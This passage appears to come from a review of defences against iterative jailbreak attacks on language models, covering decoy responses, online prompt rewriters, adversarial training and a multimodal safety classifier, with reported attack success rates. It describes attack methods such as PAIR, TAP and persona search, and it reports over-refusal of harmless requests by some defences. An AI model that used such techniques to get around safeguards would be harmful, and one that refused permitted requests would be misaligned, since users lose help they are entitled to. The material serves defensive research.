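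The test favoured ProAct because GPT-4.1-mini was the standard model for both the attacks and the defence, so the model checking the decoys was probably the same one the decoys had to fool. A different judge might be harder to mislead. The attacks also weren't designed with decoys in mind, so the results don't show how well ProAct would work against an attacker who expected them.

Zhao and colleagues report no loss of usefulness on IFEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions, because ProAct acts only when the target refuses. However, models sometimes refuse harmless requests, and ProAct would then give the user a fake harmful answer instead of a refusal. A general test of instruction following would rarely detect this.

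### A defence that learns during the attack

Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025), in *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, put a small model in front of the target to rewrite every incoming prompt. They first trained it to recover the original request from a disguised one, then used reinforcement learning to reward refusals of harmful requests and good answers to harmless ones. During use, whenever the target refuses a prompt, the system treats it as harmful and updates the rewriter so that the target is more likely to refuse similar prompts.

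An attack sends many near-copies of the same prompt, which could push the rewriter too far in one direction. To prevent this, Kaneko and colleagues split each update g into a part parallel to the average of past updates and a part at right angles to it, and shrink the parallel part:

$$g' = \lambda g^{\parallel} + g^{\perp}, \qquad \lambda = 0.01.$$

PAIR succeeded against GPT-4o-mini 69% of the time and TAP 62%, with Llama Guard scoring the responses. The rewriter reduced these rates to 43% and 41% even without learning in use, while SmoothLLM reduced them only to 60% and 50%. Learning in use further lowered the success rate of another attack, AutoDAN, from 40% to 23%. Kaneko and colleagues left each attack out of the training data when they tested against it, so the gains don't come from memorising that attack's prompts.

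Answers to harmless requests also improved slightly by the paper's measure. But harmful requests made up about a third of the evaluation set, which is probably far more than in ordinary traffic. The system might do worse with fewer attacks to learn from and more mistaken refusals among the prompts it treats as harmful.

### Training on what a search finds

Developers can also use successful prompts to train the target. In MACE, Li and Song's system, tree search supplies training examples for both an attacker and a defender over four rounds. Each round uses prompts from the current attacker against the current defender, prompts from the new attacker against the previous defender, and old prompts that still work after the latest update. The defender's reward rises when its responses are less harmful and more responsible. Training a 7B model takes about six hours on eight H800 GPUs.

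Across the four models in the table above, this training cut TAP's average success rate from 61% to 8%. Its effect on harmless requests was fairly small. Llama-3-8B, for instance, refused 63.9% of harmless requests after the training, up from 61.8%, on test sets chosen because they provoke mistaken refusals. Its helpfulness score fell from 7.00 to 6.82 out of 10. SmoothLLM raised the refusal rate to 71.4%.

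The defender also resisted attacks outside the main comparison. ProAdvPrompter, which writes strings to attach to a request, succeeded 16.2% of the time against it, compared with 24.2% against SafeDecoding. But MACE's final attacker succeeded on 17.5% of held-out goals, about twice TAP's rate. Tests with older attacks can therefore make a newly trained model look safer than it is.

Yan and colleagues found all their training conversations by running the MUSE search against Llama-3-8B. They train on the final responses and on earlier turns that were often followed by a successful jailbreak in the search. The model rewrites its own response to be safer and is then trained to prefer the rewrite. The table compares this training with standard preference training, using jailbreak success rates on HarmBench.

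| Model | Attack | Before | Standard training | MUSE training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | MUSE | 36.0% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | ActorAttack | 14.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | MUSE | 44.5% | 7.0% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | ActorAttack | 13.0% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MUSE | 78.5% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ActorAttack | 57.0% | 38.5% | 14.5% |

Standard training accounts for most of the improvement on the Llama models. The extra turns seem to help most against ActorAttack on Qwen, where they lowered the success rate by another 24 points. Qwen remained vulnerable to the MUSE attack itself, so examples collected from one family of models may protect another less well.

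The training also helped against PAIR, although it used no single-prompt attacks. PAIR's success rate fell from 9.5% and 22% to zero on the two Llama models, and from 19% to 2% on Qwen. The training helped much less against attacks that hide the request in code, and attacks in other languages succeeded as often as before on Qwen. Llama-3-8B's scores on mathematics and general knowledge barely changed, but its score for open conversation fell from 7.14 to 6.71 out of 10. None of these benchmarks is designed to measure mistaken refusals.

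### A high score on a fixed test can mislead

Morasso and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 300 prompts from their persona-based searches. Each training response was a refusal that named the goal and the strategies in the prompt. They tested the models on 400 HarmBench prompts and 400 ordinary instructions. The models refused 26% to 36% of the harmful prompts before training and 96% to 100% afterward. The published precision of 94% to 97% implies that the trained models also refused about 12 to 26 of the ordinary instructions, or 3% to 6%.

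When the researchers ran the persona search again, the three models' results differed much more than those scores had. With Granite 3.3 8B as both attacker and target, the success rate fell from 100% to 33.7%, and the average number of queries rose from 85 to 433. Against Qwen 3.5 9B, the success rate fell by 30 to 77 points, depending on the attacker. Llama 3.1 8B had caught nearly every prompt in a fixed set, but it was only slightly harder to jailbreak with the adaptive search, although the search needed two to four times as many queries.

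The kind of training example also matters. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, trained models to state a request's real purpose before answering. They used 100 disguised harmful requests, none of them from PAIR, and several times as many harmless ones. PAIR's success rate fell from 88% to 19% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 99% to 22% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 98% to 40% on GPT-4.1-mini. After ordinary safety fine-tuning on undisguised requests, it was 96% or higher on all three. This supports training on the disguised prompts that a search produces, though the gain could also come from having the model state the intent first.

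### Training a filter on tree-search conversations

Developers can use the jailbreaks a search finds to train a separate filter instead of the target model. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVAShield*, used Monte Carlo tree search to find harmful conversations containing both text and images. Starting from 348 harmful goals, they collected 756 unsafe conversations with GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. They added 2,000 safe conversations from an existing dataset and made altered copies, bringing the total to 4,484. They used most of these to train a 7B classifier.

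On 330 held-out conversations, LLaVAShield detected unsafe responses with an F1 score of 92%, compared with 78% for GPT-5-mini and 28% for Llama Guard 4. For unsafe user messages, the scores were 96%, 75% and 14%. LLaVAShield had an advantage in this test because its training and test conversations come from the same sources. It could score well partly by learning how conversations from the attack program differ from ordinary ones.

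Huang and colleagues also tested LLaVAShield on two outside benchmarks. On MM-SafetyBench, it caught 98% of unsafe examples, compared with 44% for Llama Guard 4. On VLGuard, it caught 99% of the unsafe examples, but its published accuracy, recall and precision imply that it also flagged about 35% of the safe ones. GPT-5-mini caught 77% of the unsafe examples and, by the same calculation, flagged about 2% of the safe ones. LLaVAShield therefore generalises well to new harmful material but would need better calibration before it could screen ordinary traffic.

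### Toolkits and practice

*Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025), an overview of red teaming, lists PAIR and TAP among the most common attacks in the research literature. Toolkits such as garak and PyRIT make TAP easy to run, but that doesn't show how often companies use it before releasing a model.

Testers who use these tools on a model with added defences should check the query limit first. PyRIT's default limit of 24 target queries per goal is far below the average of 433 in the persona search against the retrained Granite model. A run with that limit could easily have missed most of the jailbreaks that the longer search found.
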